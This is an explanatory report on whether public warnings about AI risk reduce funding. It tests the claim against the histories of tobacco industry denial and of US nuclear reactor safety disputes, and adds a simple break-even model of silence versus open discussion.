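# Does talking about AI risk harm funding? The argument and the precedents of tobacco, nuclear power and climate change

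## What the argument claims and how history can test it

The funding argument is the claim that public warnings about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) will reduce the money available for AI or damage the field's standing, so people who work on AI are better off not mentioning those dangers. Both academics and company executives have made this argument. Critics usually respond with historical examples of tobacco companies, the nuclear industry and oil companies keeping quiet about risks or playing them down. They argue that this kind of silence does more harm in the end than candor would have.

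The argument is that AI research needs money, and that the legislators, investors and customers who supply it listen to experts. If experts tell them that AI might do serious harm, some will pay less and others will demand rules that slow the work down. The harm is uncertain and perhaps far off, while the loss of funding is real and comes soon, so a researcher who cares about the field should keep such worries out of public view.

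Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that advanced AI could be catastrophic. On a slide in *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) listed "Don't mention risks, it might be bad for funding" among the reasons people give for ignoring the problem. His answer, written underneath, was "See nuclear power, GMOs, tobacco, global warming" (GMOs are genetically modified organisms, mostly crops). Russell gives no reasoning on the slide for any of the four examples, and they are quite different kinds of case.

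The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls the same objection "Keep it Quiet" in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalog of reasons for dismissing AI risk. According to this objection, talk of danger may jeopardize research funding, bring on government regulation and set off another "AI winter", a period like the 1970s or the late 1980s when funding for AI and interest in it fell. Yampolskiy also reports that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried about its effect on funding for AI research. He doesn't name the researchers, so this is an anecdote, but it suggests that people act on the argument in private as well as defending it in print.

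The argument consists of a prediction, that warnings reduce funding, and advice, that people should therefore not warn. History can test the prediction fairly directly. Testing the advice requires more evidence, because it also depends on the consequences of silence. A field could lose money by speaking up and still lose less than it would have by keeping quiet.

### Four things at stake

"Funding" can mean several kinds of money, and one can rise while another falls. The worry about reputation is a separate concern.

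Public research funding is government money for research and development. Academics who remember the AI winters tend to have this funding in mind, because a few officials can cut a research budget in a single decision.

Private investment is company spending, venture capital, loans and share sales that pay for building and selling a technology. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made this version of the argument most bluntly. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*, he said on a podcast in January 2026 that relentless pessimism is "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". This form of the claim is slightly unusual because Huang says the lost investment would also have made AI safer. His quoted remarks give no figure for that loss. He has a stake in the argument, since Nvidia's hardware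 powers much of the AI industry, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Safety research, which studies how a technology could cause harm and how to prevent it, has its own funding, and warnings might well increase it. According to notes on Russell's views published by Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organization, there was little research on AI risks in February 2014. Less than two years later, Russell and Tegmark (2015) wrote that 2015 had brought major growth in funding for work on making AI safe and beneficial. By then, thousands of AI researchers had endorsed two open letters, one supporting that work and one opposing offensive autonomous weapons. Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark were advocates answering a hostile think-tank report, and the timing alone can't show that the letters produced the money. Still, this growth is the opposite of what one would expect for safety research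 if the funding argument were right.

The same pattern raises the suspicion that people warn about AI in order to be paid to study it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that safety researchers are comparatively few and that if safety proved easy and they all lost their jobs, humanity would be better off. That is true, but it doesn't show why anyone gives these warnings. Warnings also don't always help safety funding. Yampolskiy concedes that theoretical results showing that some forms of AI control are impossible might reduce it and discourage newcomers from entering the field.

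Credibility is how much an audience trusts a speaker or a field, and researchers usually measure it by survey. A scientist who warns of a danger might look like a crank while the field gains a reputation for honesty, or the reverse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing human extinction, cites work arguing that climate scientists may systematically understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers do the same, their recorded warnings are milder than their beliefs, and the record will be a poor guide to how franker warnings would affect credibility.

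### From a warning to a smaller budget

The funding argument is right only if a chain of events occurs. Someone issues a warning, and the public, or the officials and investors who matter, come to believe it. Their belief then lowers demand for the product, produces stricter rules or shrinks a budget, and the resulting loss is large enough to notice. Huang described a shorter version of this chain, which Landymore quotes in *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*: "Doomer messages causes policy, and that policy may affect the industry in some way." ("Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.) His wording leaves open both the size of the effect and its direction.

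Some evidence supports the step from warning to belief. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard University about existential risk from AI (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Their median estimate of that risk, if advanced AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who answered afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But the attendees had chosen to come, and at least half of them already put the risk at 50% or more. The shift was also smaller among people who already knew the topic well. If that holds more generally, warnings should change the estimates of experienced officials and investors less than those of the general public.

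The later steps are less certain. Belief doesn't automatically lead to policy. *ARCHES* points out that views on climate change correlate strongly with party affiliation, and a warning that persuades only one party's voters may produce no law.

Yampolskiy writes that AI developers fear stricter rules. They worry that a first concession might bring extra safety costs and make them less competitive, then lead to a moratorium like the one on human cloning, or even an outright ban on further research. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports that Russell dismisses one part of this fear, the idea that people who raise AI risk will call for regulation of basic research. He wants the field to change its goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. This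 may reassure his colleagues about his own intentions, but the funding argument is mostly about legislatures, and Russell's position is little evidence of what a frightened legislature would do after hearing him.

Rules and precautions also don't have to reduce spending. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, notes that full-speed development helps Nvidia sell chips, and that a shift toward security against rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would also increase demand for them. If a warning drives money out of one part of an industry, some of it may move to another part.

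### Counterfactuals and confounders

Suppose a chemist warns in March that a paint contains a toxic solvent. In May the paint factory burns down, and by July the company's sales have fallen by 30%. Measuring the warning's effect would require knowing what July sales would have been if the chemist had said nothing. That unobserved alternative is called the counterfactual. The fire is a confounder, another cause that could explain the fall. Now suppose a second company sold the same paint and faced the same warning but had no fire, and its sales fell by 4%. Then the warning probably accounts for about 4 points of the first company's loss, and the fire for most of the rest.

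Real industries rarely supply such a convenient second company. Three confounders recur in the precedents.

- Accidents. An accident can frighten the public whether or not anybody predicted it.
- Costs. Buyers may abandon a technology because it has become too expensive.
- Broken promises. Funders may lose patience with a field that announced more than it could deliver, which is a common explanation of the AI winters.

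These causes can also be hard to separate from the warnings. If warnings lead to stricter rules and the rules raise construction costs, then the warnings did some of their damage through those costs, and an analyst who treats the costs as a separate cause will underestimate the warnings' effect. Accidents can lead an analyst to overestimate it instead. A warning that people ignored for years can suddenly become persuasive after an accident, and it seems odd to blame the person who gave it for what follows.

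A confounder can also hide a loss. If investment in a technology doubles in a year full of warnings, the warnings didn't stop the boom, but investment might have tripled without them. So growth alone can't refute the funding argument; it can only limit how large the effect is likely to have been. It also helps to check whether the investors or agencies that heard the warnings behaved differently from those that didn't.

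### Why people cite each precedent

Both sides cite nuclear power as a precedent. Those who favor reticence see a useful technology that public fear held back. Russell draws the opposite lesson. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (October 2019), he blamed the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima for severely curtailing the industry's growth. Records of reactor orders can help settle whether the accidents did most of the damage or rising costs had already done it.

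Tobacco is the standard case of concealment. Yampolskiy writes that company representatives assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe and non-addictive. This is a strong reason to distrust an industry's reassurances. But the funding argument is about money, and denial may have been very profitable for the companies. If it was, tobacco is only weak evidence that silence is bad for business.

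People cite climate change as a precedent for two reasons. In Yampolskiy's account, oil companies rejected public concern about fossil fuels despite knowing better, which makes them another case of concealment. Climate scientists gave the warnings, and people cite their field as one that attracted research money by doing so. These two groups had different sources of funding, but in AI they overlap, since some of the companies that build the most advanced systems also issue some of the loudest warnings. This limits how far either precedent applies to AI. Modified crops, the remaining item on Russell's slide, belong with gene splicing and nanotechnology, fields in which researchers themselves raised possible dangers early on.

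### A break-even calculation

The simple arithmetic model below, which is this report's own and uses invented numbers, shows what the two sides would have to disagree about.

Let F be the funding a field would receive if nobody warned and nothing went wrong. Warnings cost it a share d of that money. A serious accident happens with probability p₀ if the field keeps silent and p₁ if it discusses the risks openly, and an accident costs it a share c of whatever funding it then has. On average:

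- silence yields F(1 − p₀c)
- discussion yields F(1 − d)(1 − p₁c)

Discussion leaves the field with more money whenever d is smaller than c(p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁c).

Take p₀ = 0.3, p₁ = 0.15 and c = 0.6, so that openness halves the chance of an accident and an accident wipes out 60% of funding. Silence then keeps 82% of F on average. Discussion keeps 91% before the cost of the warnings themselves, and it comes out ahead if d is below about 9.9%. The threshold is sensitive to the inputs:

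| Assumption | p₀ | p₁ | c | Silence keeps | Discussion does better if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 82% | 9.9% |
| Openness prevents few accidents | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 82% | 3.5% |
| Funders forgive an accident | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 94% | 3.1% |
| Accidents are rare anyway | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 97% | 1.5% |

The gap between p₀ and p₁ matters most. If talking about risks prevents no accidents, the threshold falls to zero and any loss from warnings has no offsetting benefit. The psychologist Steven Pinker comes close to that position. In Russell's summary, he argues that nobody needs to call attention to AI's risks because advanced societies have a culture of safety that will remove them. Russell answers that such a culture consists of people pointing out possible failures, so p₁ is lower than p₀ because people speak up.

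The share c may also depend on what the field did beforehand. Funders could react more harshly if they discover that researchers hid a known danger than if researchers had warned them. If c is 0.8 after silence and stays at 0.6 after open discussion, the threshold in the starting example rises from 9.9% to about 16.5%.

However, the cost d comes early, while the accident may come decades later or never, so someone with a grant to renew next spring may prefer to stay silent even when silence would hurt the field as a whole.

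The model leaves out the possibility that warnings attract money, as they may have done for AI safety research in 2015. In that case d is negative, and discussion is better for funding even if it prevents no accidents. The model also leaves out harm to people, because it counts an accident only by its effect on later funding. A result in favor of silence would therefore mean only that silence is better for the field's budget. People injured in an accident would still have had good reason to want the warning.

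## Tobacco from 1950: an industry that denied the risk

Cigarette companies did what the funding argument calls for more thoroughly than anyone else on Russell's list. They kept what they knew about the danger private and paid other people to dispute it in public. The first strong warnings came more than 70 years ago, so we can now see both what the companies lost because of the warnings and what they later paid for denying them.

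### The evidence of 1950 to 1953

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. But the evidence that alarmed tobacco companies came in the early 1950s.

In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham (1950) collected 684 cases of lung cancer. Among the men, 96.5% had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7% of male hospital patients without cancer. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill (1950) matched 709 lung cancer patients with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other illnesses. Almost every man in both groups smoked, but nonsmokers made up only 0.3% of the men with lung cancer, compared with 4.2% of the others.

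Comparisons like these can't rule out a third factor, perhaps inherited, that makes people both smoke and develop cancer. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported an experiment that weakened this objection. They painted tar condensed from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice, and 44% developed skin cancers. The experiment didn't prove that smoking causes lung cancer in humans, but the companies could no longer say that the evidence against cigarettes was only statistical.

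### How the companies answered

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They turned to John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it, because research money could draw attention to the scientists who still doubted the link between smoking and cancer. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the plan depended on creating conflicts of interest between the industry and academic scientists.

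On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said that the mouse experiments were not conclusive and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They also promised to put people's health above every other business consideration and to help pay for research into smoking.

The money went through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. Its grants supported university scientists, and much of their work was on the general biology of cancer, such as heredity and viruses, which was unlikely to produce evidence against cigarettes. Some of it was respectable science. But industry lawyers were also involved in separate "special projects" and managed special accounts outside the council's ordinary grants. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who later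 heard the government's fraud case against the industry, covered both in detail in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). She also described the council's newsletters and press releases, which were more public relations than research.

The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson stated the aim plainly in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." The memo described doubt as the best means of competing with the facts already in the public's mind. Promoting doubt about the science of a product's harms to delay regulation is now called the tobacco strategy. Companies that use it only need officials and customers to think that scientists haven't settled the question.

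The name may overstate tobacco's role in originating the practice. The sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) notes that fossil-fuel and chemical companies later adopted the practice.

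Some of the doubt in 1954 was honest. Kessler accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, even as the evidence grew. She faulted the companies for denying any link in public while acknowledging one in internal documents. She did not accept their lawyers' argument that the pledges in the Frank Statement were sincere when the companies made them and that the industry kept them for decades.

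### What the warnings did to sales

Warnings reduced smoking, but much more slowly than the funding argument implies. The figures below are rounded from US Department of Agriculture estimates.

| Year | Cigarettes per US adult | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 3,890 | Before the mouse experiment |
| 1954 | 3,550 | Year of the Frank Statement |
| 1963 | 4,350 | Highest year on record |
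| 1964 | 4,190 | Surgeon General's report |
| 1966 | 4,290 | First warning labels on packs |
| 1980 | 3,850 | Nine years after cigarette advertising left US radio and television |

Consumption per adult fell by about 9% between 1952 and 1954. There were no new federal restrictions on smoking in those two years, so the news about cancer probably caused most of the drop. The true loss was likely larger, since consumption had been rising and might have kept rising. But the companies recovered all of the loss, and by 1963 the average adult smoked about 22% more than in 1954.

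It's hard to say how much of that recovery the denial campaign produced, because filters also gave people a reason to keep smoking. Filter cigarettes grew from a small share of the market to most of it in the same period, and many smokers saw the filter as an answer to the cancer problem.

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, published a report that named smoking as a cause of lung cancer in men. Kessler treated the report as the point by which scientists had reached a consensus. It received heavy news coverage, and cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 3.5% that year, but two years later it had recovered most of that loss. Because the population was growing, total sales kept rising for much longer, from about 524 billion cigarettes in 1963 to a peak of about 640 billion in 1981.

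Smoking later went into a long decline. Manufacturers sold 173.5 billion cigarettes in the United States in 2022, 73% below the peak, based on Federal Trade Commission figures. Gallup found that 45% of American adults smoked in 1954. In the federal government's health survey, the share fell from 42% in 1965 to 11.6% in 2022.

Higher taxes, advertising restrictions and bans on indoor smoking contributed to this decline. Legislators passed most of these measures because scientists had shown that smoking kills, which makes them confounders of the awkward kind described earlier. The immediate reaction to the 1964 report reduced the industry's sales by a few percent, but if the laws that followed from the warning are also counted, it eventually reduced the industry's American customers by well over half.

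### Why profits survived

A company can sell fewer cigarettes every year and still make more money if it raises prices enough to make up for the lost sales. Suppose a firm sells 100 million packs a year at $2.00 each, and each pack costs $1.50 to make and sell. It earns $50 million. Over the next decade, its sales fall by 40%, to 60 million packs a year, and it raises the price to $2.50. If costs per pack stay the same, it now earns $1.00 on each pack, or $60 million a year.

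Most products would lose their buyers to alternatives under this treatment, but nicotine is addictive. The usual estimate for rich countries is that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette consumption by only about 4%. Companies also replaced the customers who quit or died. According to *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023), firms have attracted enough new smokers to support industry growth even though tobacco kills more than 8 million people a year.

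Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, shipped roughly 10% fewer cigarettes in 2023 than the year before, but still earned about $8 billion on revenues of about $24 billion.

Shareholders did even better than the profits suggest. Jeremy Siegel's *The Future for Investors* (2005) found that, of the companies in the S&P 500 stock index in 1957, Philip Morris had the highest return up to 2003, almost 20% a year against about 11% for the index. Siegel argues that fear of lawsuits and regulation kept the share price low, so investors who reinvested their dividends could buy more shares. The warnings probably did frighten investors, as the funding argument predicts, but the company didn't need their money because smokers supplied enough cash. A young industry that has to raise outside capital to build its products would be much more vulnerable to the same fear.

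### What concealment cost

The industry's largest payout came from the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, in which the major cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, mainly to compensate them for the cost of treating sick smokers, with further payments after that. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that the agreement also required the companies to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies.

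The $206 billion settlement came to about $8.2 billion a year, or about 36 cents for each of the roughly 23 billion packs Americans smoked in 1998. The two biggest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack on the day the states signed. Smokers, including people the industry had misled, therefore paid for much of the settlement.

Delay also made the penalty cheaper. At 5% interest, an executive in 1954 would have needed to set aside about 12 cents for every dollar due in 1998. An executive who ignored the deaths could have concluded that denial would leave shareholders better off, even if he was certain that the truth would come out.

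The federal case ended with harsher findings and less money. The U.S. Department of Justice sued the major manufacturers on September 22, 1999, under a racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run an illegal enterprise to deceive the public. Her opinion contained over 4,000 findings of fact, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's later opinion in the same case, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016).

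She rejected part of the government's case. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she found Liggett, the smallest defendant, not liable and ruled that the government had failed to prove the companies deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes.

The government had sought $280 billion in past profits. An appeals court blocked that remedy in February 2005, and Kessler cited the ruling when she declined to make the companies pay for programs to help smokers quit. CNN (2006) reported that she instead ordered them to buy newspaper advertisements about the effects of smoking and to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar". An appeals court affirmed most of her order in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' legal database entry *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009).

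The companies contested the details for years. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* says the corrective advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018, more than a decade after the ruling. Signs did not go up in nearly 200,000 shops until October 2023, after 16 years of litigation over them, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*.

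The tobacco companies lost their reputation and a great deal of money by denying the risk, but only after decades of profitable sales, and the industry survived. A better argument against silence in this case is that many people kept smoking because of it.

### Research money on both sides

The funding argument is also about researchers, and here tobacco offers evidence on what happened to scientists who warned and to scientists who reassured.

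Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking (breathing other people's smoke). Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After Barnes and Bero adjusted for the quality of the reviews and several other features, the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were still about 88 times higher for authors with industry ties.

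This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, a reader of the literature would get a distorted picture. The pattern persisted. *Tobacco in Australia* describes a 2017 review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal, in which 76% of the papers with industry-affiliated authors drew conclusions favorable to the industry and none drew unfavorable ones.

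Consultants could earn a lot by playing down the risks of tobacco. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) used the industry's internal documents to trace payments to its consultants. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, paid the biochemist Joseph Wu $3,867 for a critical letter that a heart journal then rejected. Another consultant billed $225 an hour for a similar letter. The statistician Nathan Mantel invoiced Philip Morris for $135,065 in a single year for work on secondhand smoke.

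Much of this criticism targeted Stanton Glantz himself, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. In 1990 he and a colleague estimated that secondhand smoke killed about 53,000 American nonsmokers a year. In 1994 he won a three-year grant of $598,686 from the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research, to study how advocacy affects tobacco policy. One of the study's five parts compared the industry's campaign contributions to state legislators with how those legislators acted on tobacco.

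Philip Morris drafted a plan that singled out this grant as "anti-business and anti-jobs" and proposed working through third parties and friendly members of Congress. A smokers' group with Philip Morris funding circulated a report against the grant, and an allied club ran a newspaper advertisement asking readers to write to their representatives. In July 1995 a House committee said in a report that research on campaign contributions did not belong in the NCI's portfolio. On August 4 the House passed a spending bill whose accompanying report withheld further money from Glantz.

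The American Cancer Society then pressured the subcommittee chairman, John Porter, in his home district, and 29 prominent doctors and academics defended Glantz in a *New York Times* advertisement. In April 1996 the NCI's director told Porter's subcommittee that the institute had stopped funding the part of Glantz's grant about campaign contributions. The NCI moved that money to the other parts instead of reducing the grant, and the American Cancer Society gave Glantz $74,000 to finish the part that the NCI had dropped. He ended up with about 12% more money than the original award.

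Glantz co-wrote this account, so it may favor him, as he and Landman acknowledge. The sums and the committee's words are still fairly strong evidence that a campaign against one researcher's funding nearly succeeded but failed. Glantz might also have been unusually lucky. A junior scientist at a small college wouldn't have had the support of the cancer society or a large university's lawyers. Those lawyers had to defend the university in 1997 against a lawsuit over another of his studies. Landman and Glantz warn that such harassment could discourage other scientists, but they don't measure how many it discouraged.

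The threat to Glantz's grant also doesn't fit the funding argument. It arose because the tobacco industry tried to punish him for threatening its sales, not because his warning made members of Congress afraid of smoke and led them to cut research on it.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike most technologies, cigarettes harm people when used exactly as the maker intended. This matters for Huang's version of the funding argument, in which warnings scare away the investment that would make AI safer. If warnings scare people away from cigarettes, the industry shrinks and health improves as a direct result.

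*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes a program that the NCI ran in the 1970s with the primary goal of developing a safer cigarette. The NCI invited tobacco companies to join the planning committee, assuming that they wanted safer products too. The program did not produce a safe cigarette. Companies sold "light" and low-tar brands, and Kessler found that they had distorted the truth about those brands to discourage smokers from quitting.

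The people who warned about smoking also had little to lose from lower cigarette sales. Doll and Hill's work did not depend on the tobacco industry's growth, and public health agencies had good reason to fund more of it. An AI researcher who warns about AI may be putting their own field's funding at risk, so the smoking scientists are a poor comparison on this point.

The tobacco case is much better evidence about motives. Executives with a profitable product denied a danger acknowledged in their own documents, and they did so through scientists and citizens' groups that looked independent. That explains why critics of AI companies make the comparison so readily. But it doesn't justify assuming that every skeptic is paid by the industry, since some of the scientists who doubted the cancer link in 1954 were waiting for better evidence. A reader at the time would have had trouble telling them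 from the ones the industry was about to fund.

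## Nuclear power to 1979: official reassurance and falling orders

Unlike the scientists who warned about smoking, many of the people who doubted the safety of American nuclear reactors in the early 1970s worked for the program they were criticizing, which makes them more like AI researchers. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which reassured the public, was also quite different from a tobacco company. It was a government agency with a legal duty to protect people from reactors, and its leaders seem to have believed that reactors were safe enough.

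### Promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) already ran the US nuclear weapons program when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to also encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) argues that these duties proved incompatible within a single agency. The AEC put weapons and promotion first, which gradually damaged its credibility on safety. Walker and Wellock were both historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

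Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, made an early version of the funding argument in 1955. He worried that nuclear power, which he considered a great benefit to mankind, would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". But supporters of nuclear power also knew that an accident could destroy the industry or set it back by many years. They were weighing the same trade-off as in the break-even calculation above, though without numbers.

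In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, privately told the commissioners that nobody yet knew enough to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of this advice. In August it granted a conditional construction permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance said that waiting for proper assurance "might delay a very important program". Part of the reactor's core melted in October 1966, but nobody was injured.

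The AEC said that accidents were very unlikely, though Walker and Wellock note that it never promised they were impossible. It was much less willing to publish its own experts' doubts or its estimates of how bad an accident might be.

### Three studies of a reactor accident

The AEC published the first of these estimates in March 1957, in a Brookhaven National Laboratory study known by its document number, WASH-740. WASH-740 estimated that, in the worst case it considered, a reactor accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. That case assumed terrible weather, no containment building and the release of half of the core's radioactive material. The study put the yearly chance of such an accident at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor.

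Companies were already worried about paying for a disaster. General Electric was building a reactor for the utility Commonwealth Edison, and in 1957 the company's Francis McCune told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that it would stop work unless the government helped with insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor. That August, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million from the government and capped the industry's liability. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted a limit because he didn't want to give the industry a "blank check", and he picked $500 million rather arbitrarily. The total of $560 million was 8% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case, although Congress could vote to pay more.

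*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) defends liability caps of this kind on the grounds that premiums for such a large and uncertain risk would otherwise be prohibitive. The industry's own talk of catastrophe had brought it a subsidy, which the funding argument doesn't predict. But McCune was asking Congress to share the risk, not asking anyone to slow down, so his success is weak evidence of how legislators would treat a critic.

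In 1964 and 1965 Brookhaven scientists revised the study for the much larger reactors that manufacturers were then designing. Their new worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. This time the AEC did not publish the results. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in 1965 that the consequences of an accident could be worse than the 1957 study had estimated, but left out the numbers. The AEC released the files only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. One of the papers compared the area a disaster might affect with the state of Pennsylvania.

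The AEC reasonably objected to the figures because they depended on extreme assumptions. But it could have published the figures with their assumptions, as it had done in 1957. Because it waited eight years, its critics had evidence of a cover-up as well as a frightening number.

The third study tried to show how likely accidents were. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to lead it, and the NRC published the final version, WASH-1400, in October 1975. Rasmussen's team used fault trees. They started with a failure, such as no cooling water reaching the core, and worked backward through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail one time in 10,000.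 But if both also depend on a cable that fails one time in 1,000, the system is about 11 times as likely to fail. The estimate depends heavily on whether the analysts have found all the shared weaknesses.

The team estimated that a reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. With 70 reactors running, that meant one core melt in the country about every 290 years. An executive summary compared the risk of an accident that killed 1,000 people with the risk of a meteor doing the same.

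A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in September 1978 that the method was valuable but the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also found that the summary described the full study poorly. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary. About ten weeks later, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core, according to the NRC.

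### The emergency cooling hearings

Rasmussen's study came after a long public fight over the emergency system that floods a reactor's core if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the materials left over from splitting uranium are radioactive. If the system doesn't flood the core again within about a minute, the metal casing around the fuel ruptures and the core begins to melt.

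In late 1970 AEC contractors in Idaho tested this system on a small model. Steam rushing out of the broken pipe carried the emergency water away with it. The model was too crude to prove that a real reactor would fail, but the test discredited the computer programs engineers used to show that reactors were safe, because those programs had predicted that the water would reach the core.

The best account of what followed is *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1974 chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, who sympathized with the critics but quote much of the testimony directly. In June 1971 the AEC adopted "interim criteria" for emergency cooling, which every reactor then running or awaiting a license could meet. That month it stopped funding experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where fuel rods had swelled and burst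 at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the new criteria. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after such a loss of water.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, publicized the Idaho results in July 1971, and two national television networks reported the story that evening. Critics then began to raise emergency cooling at the licensing hearings of one reactor after another. The AEC opened national hearings in January 1972 to settle the matter in a single proceeding, which lasted about a year and a half.

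The hearings went badly for the AEC because its own experts agreed with much of the criticism. Robert Colmar, a member of its regulatory staff, called the interim criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". G. Norman Lauben, who had served on the task force that wrote them, testified that a 20% change in one variable might leave an approved system unable to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said the variable was uncertain by at least that much. The head of the task force disagreed with Lauben, then admitted under questioning that Lauben understood the subject better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his concerns.

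Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, defended the criteria. When Daniel Ford, a young economist questioning him for the environmental groups, asked which documents he had consulted for his testimony, Shaw could not recall any. Shaw also agreed that "censoring" described what his office did to safety reports from Idaho, though he said he was only keeping out speculation.

In December 1973 the AEC issued final criteria that lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel casing from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The critics had wanted much more, but the AEC was partly admitting that the first rules had been too lax.

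### What it cost the people who spoke up

Colmar and his boss, Morris Rosen, had sent the task force a memo attacking its whole approach. In January 1972, as the hearings were starting, the AEC moved Rosen to an advisory job. He said he had to consider the move a promotion, and he later left the agency. Colmar asked for a transfer. Curtis Haire managed the safety program at the AEC's main contractor in Idaho. After he testified that Shaw's office was inhibiting open discussion of safety, he lost that job and went to work on "program development". Officials denied that this was a reprisal, but the president of Haire's company had warned that employees whose comments upset the AEC might not keep their positions.

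Some researchers also lost funding. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California, argued from 1969 that the agency's radiation limits were too loose. The AEC proposed stricter limits for reactors in 1971, but Tamplin still lost most of his staff. Gofman left Livermore in 1973 after the AEC stopped funding his research on chromosomes and cancer.

Alvin Weinberg was the most senior person to suffer. He had directed Oak Ridge since 1955 and had promoted nuclear power for longer. During the hearings he wrote to James Schlesinger, Seaborg's successor as AEC chairman, that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. He also told his staff to testify fully and honestly, as Schlesinger had requested. To protect some of those who had angered Shaw, Weinberg transferred them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw didn't control.

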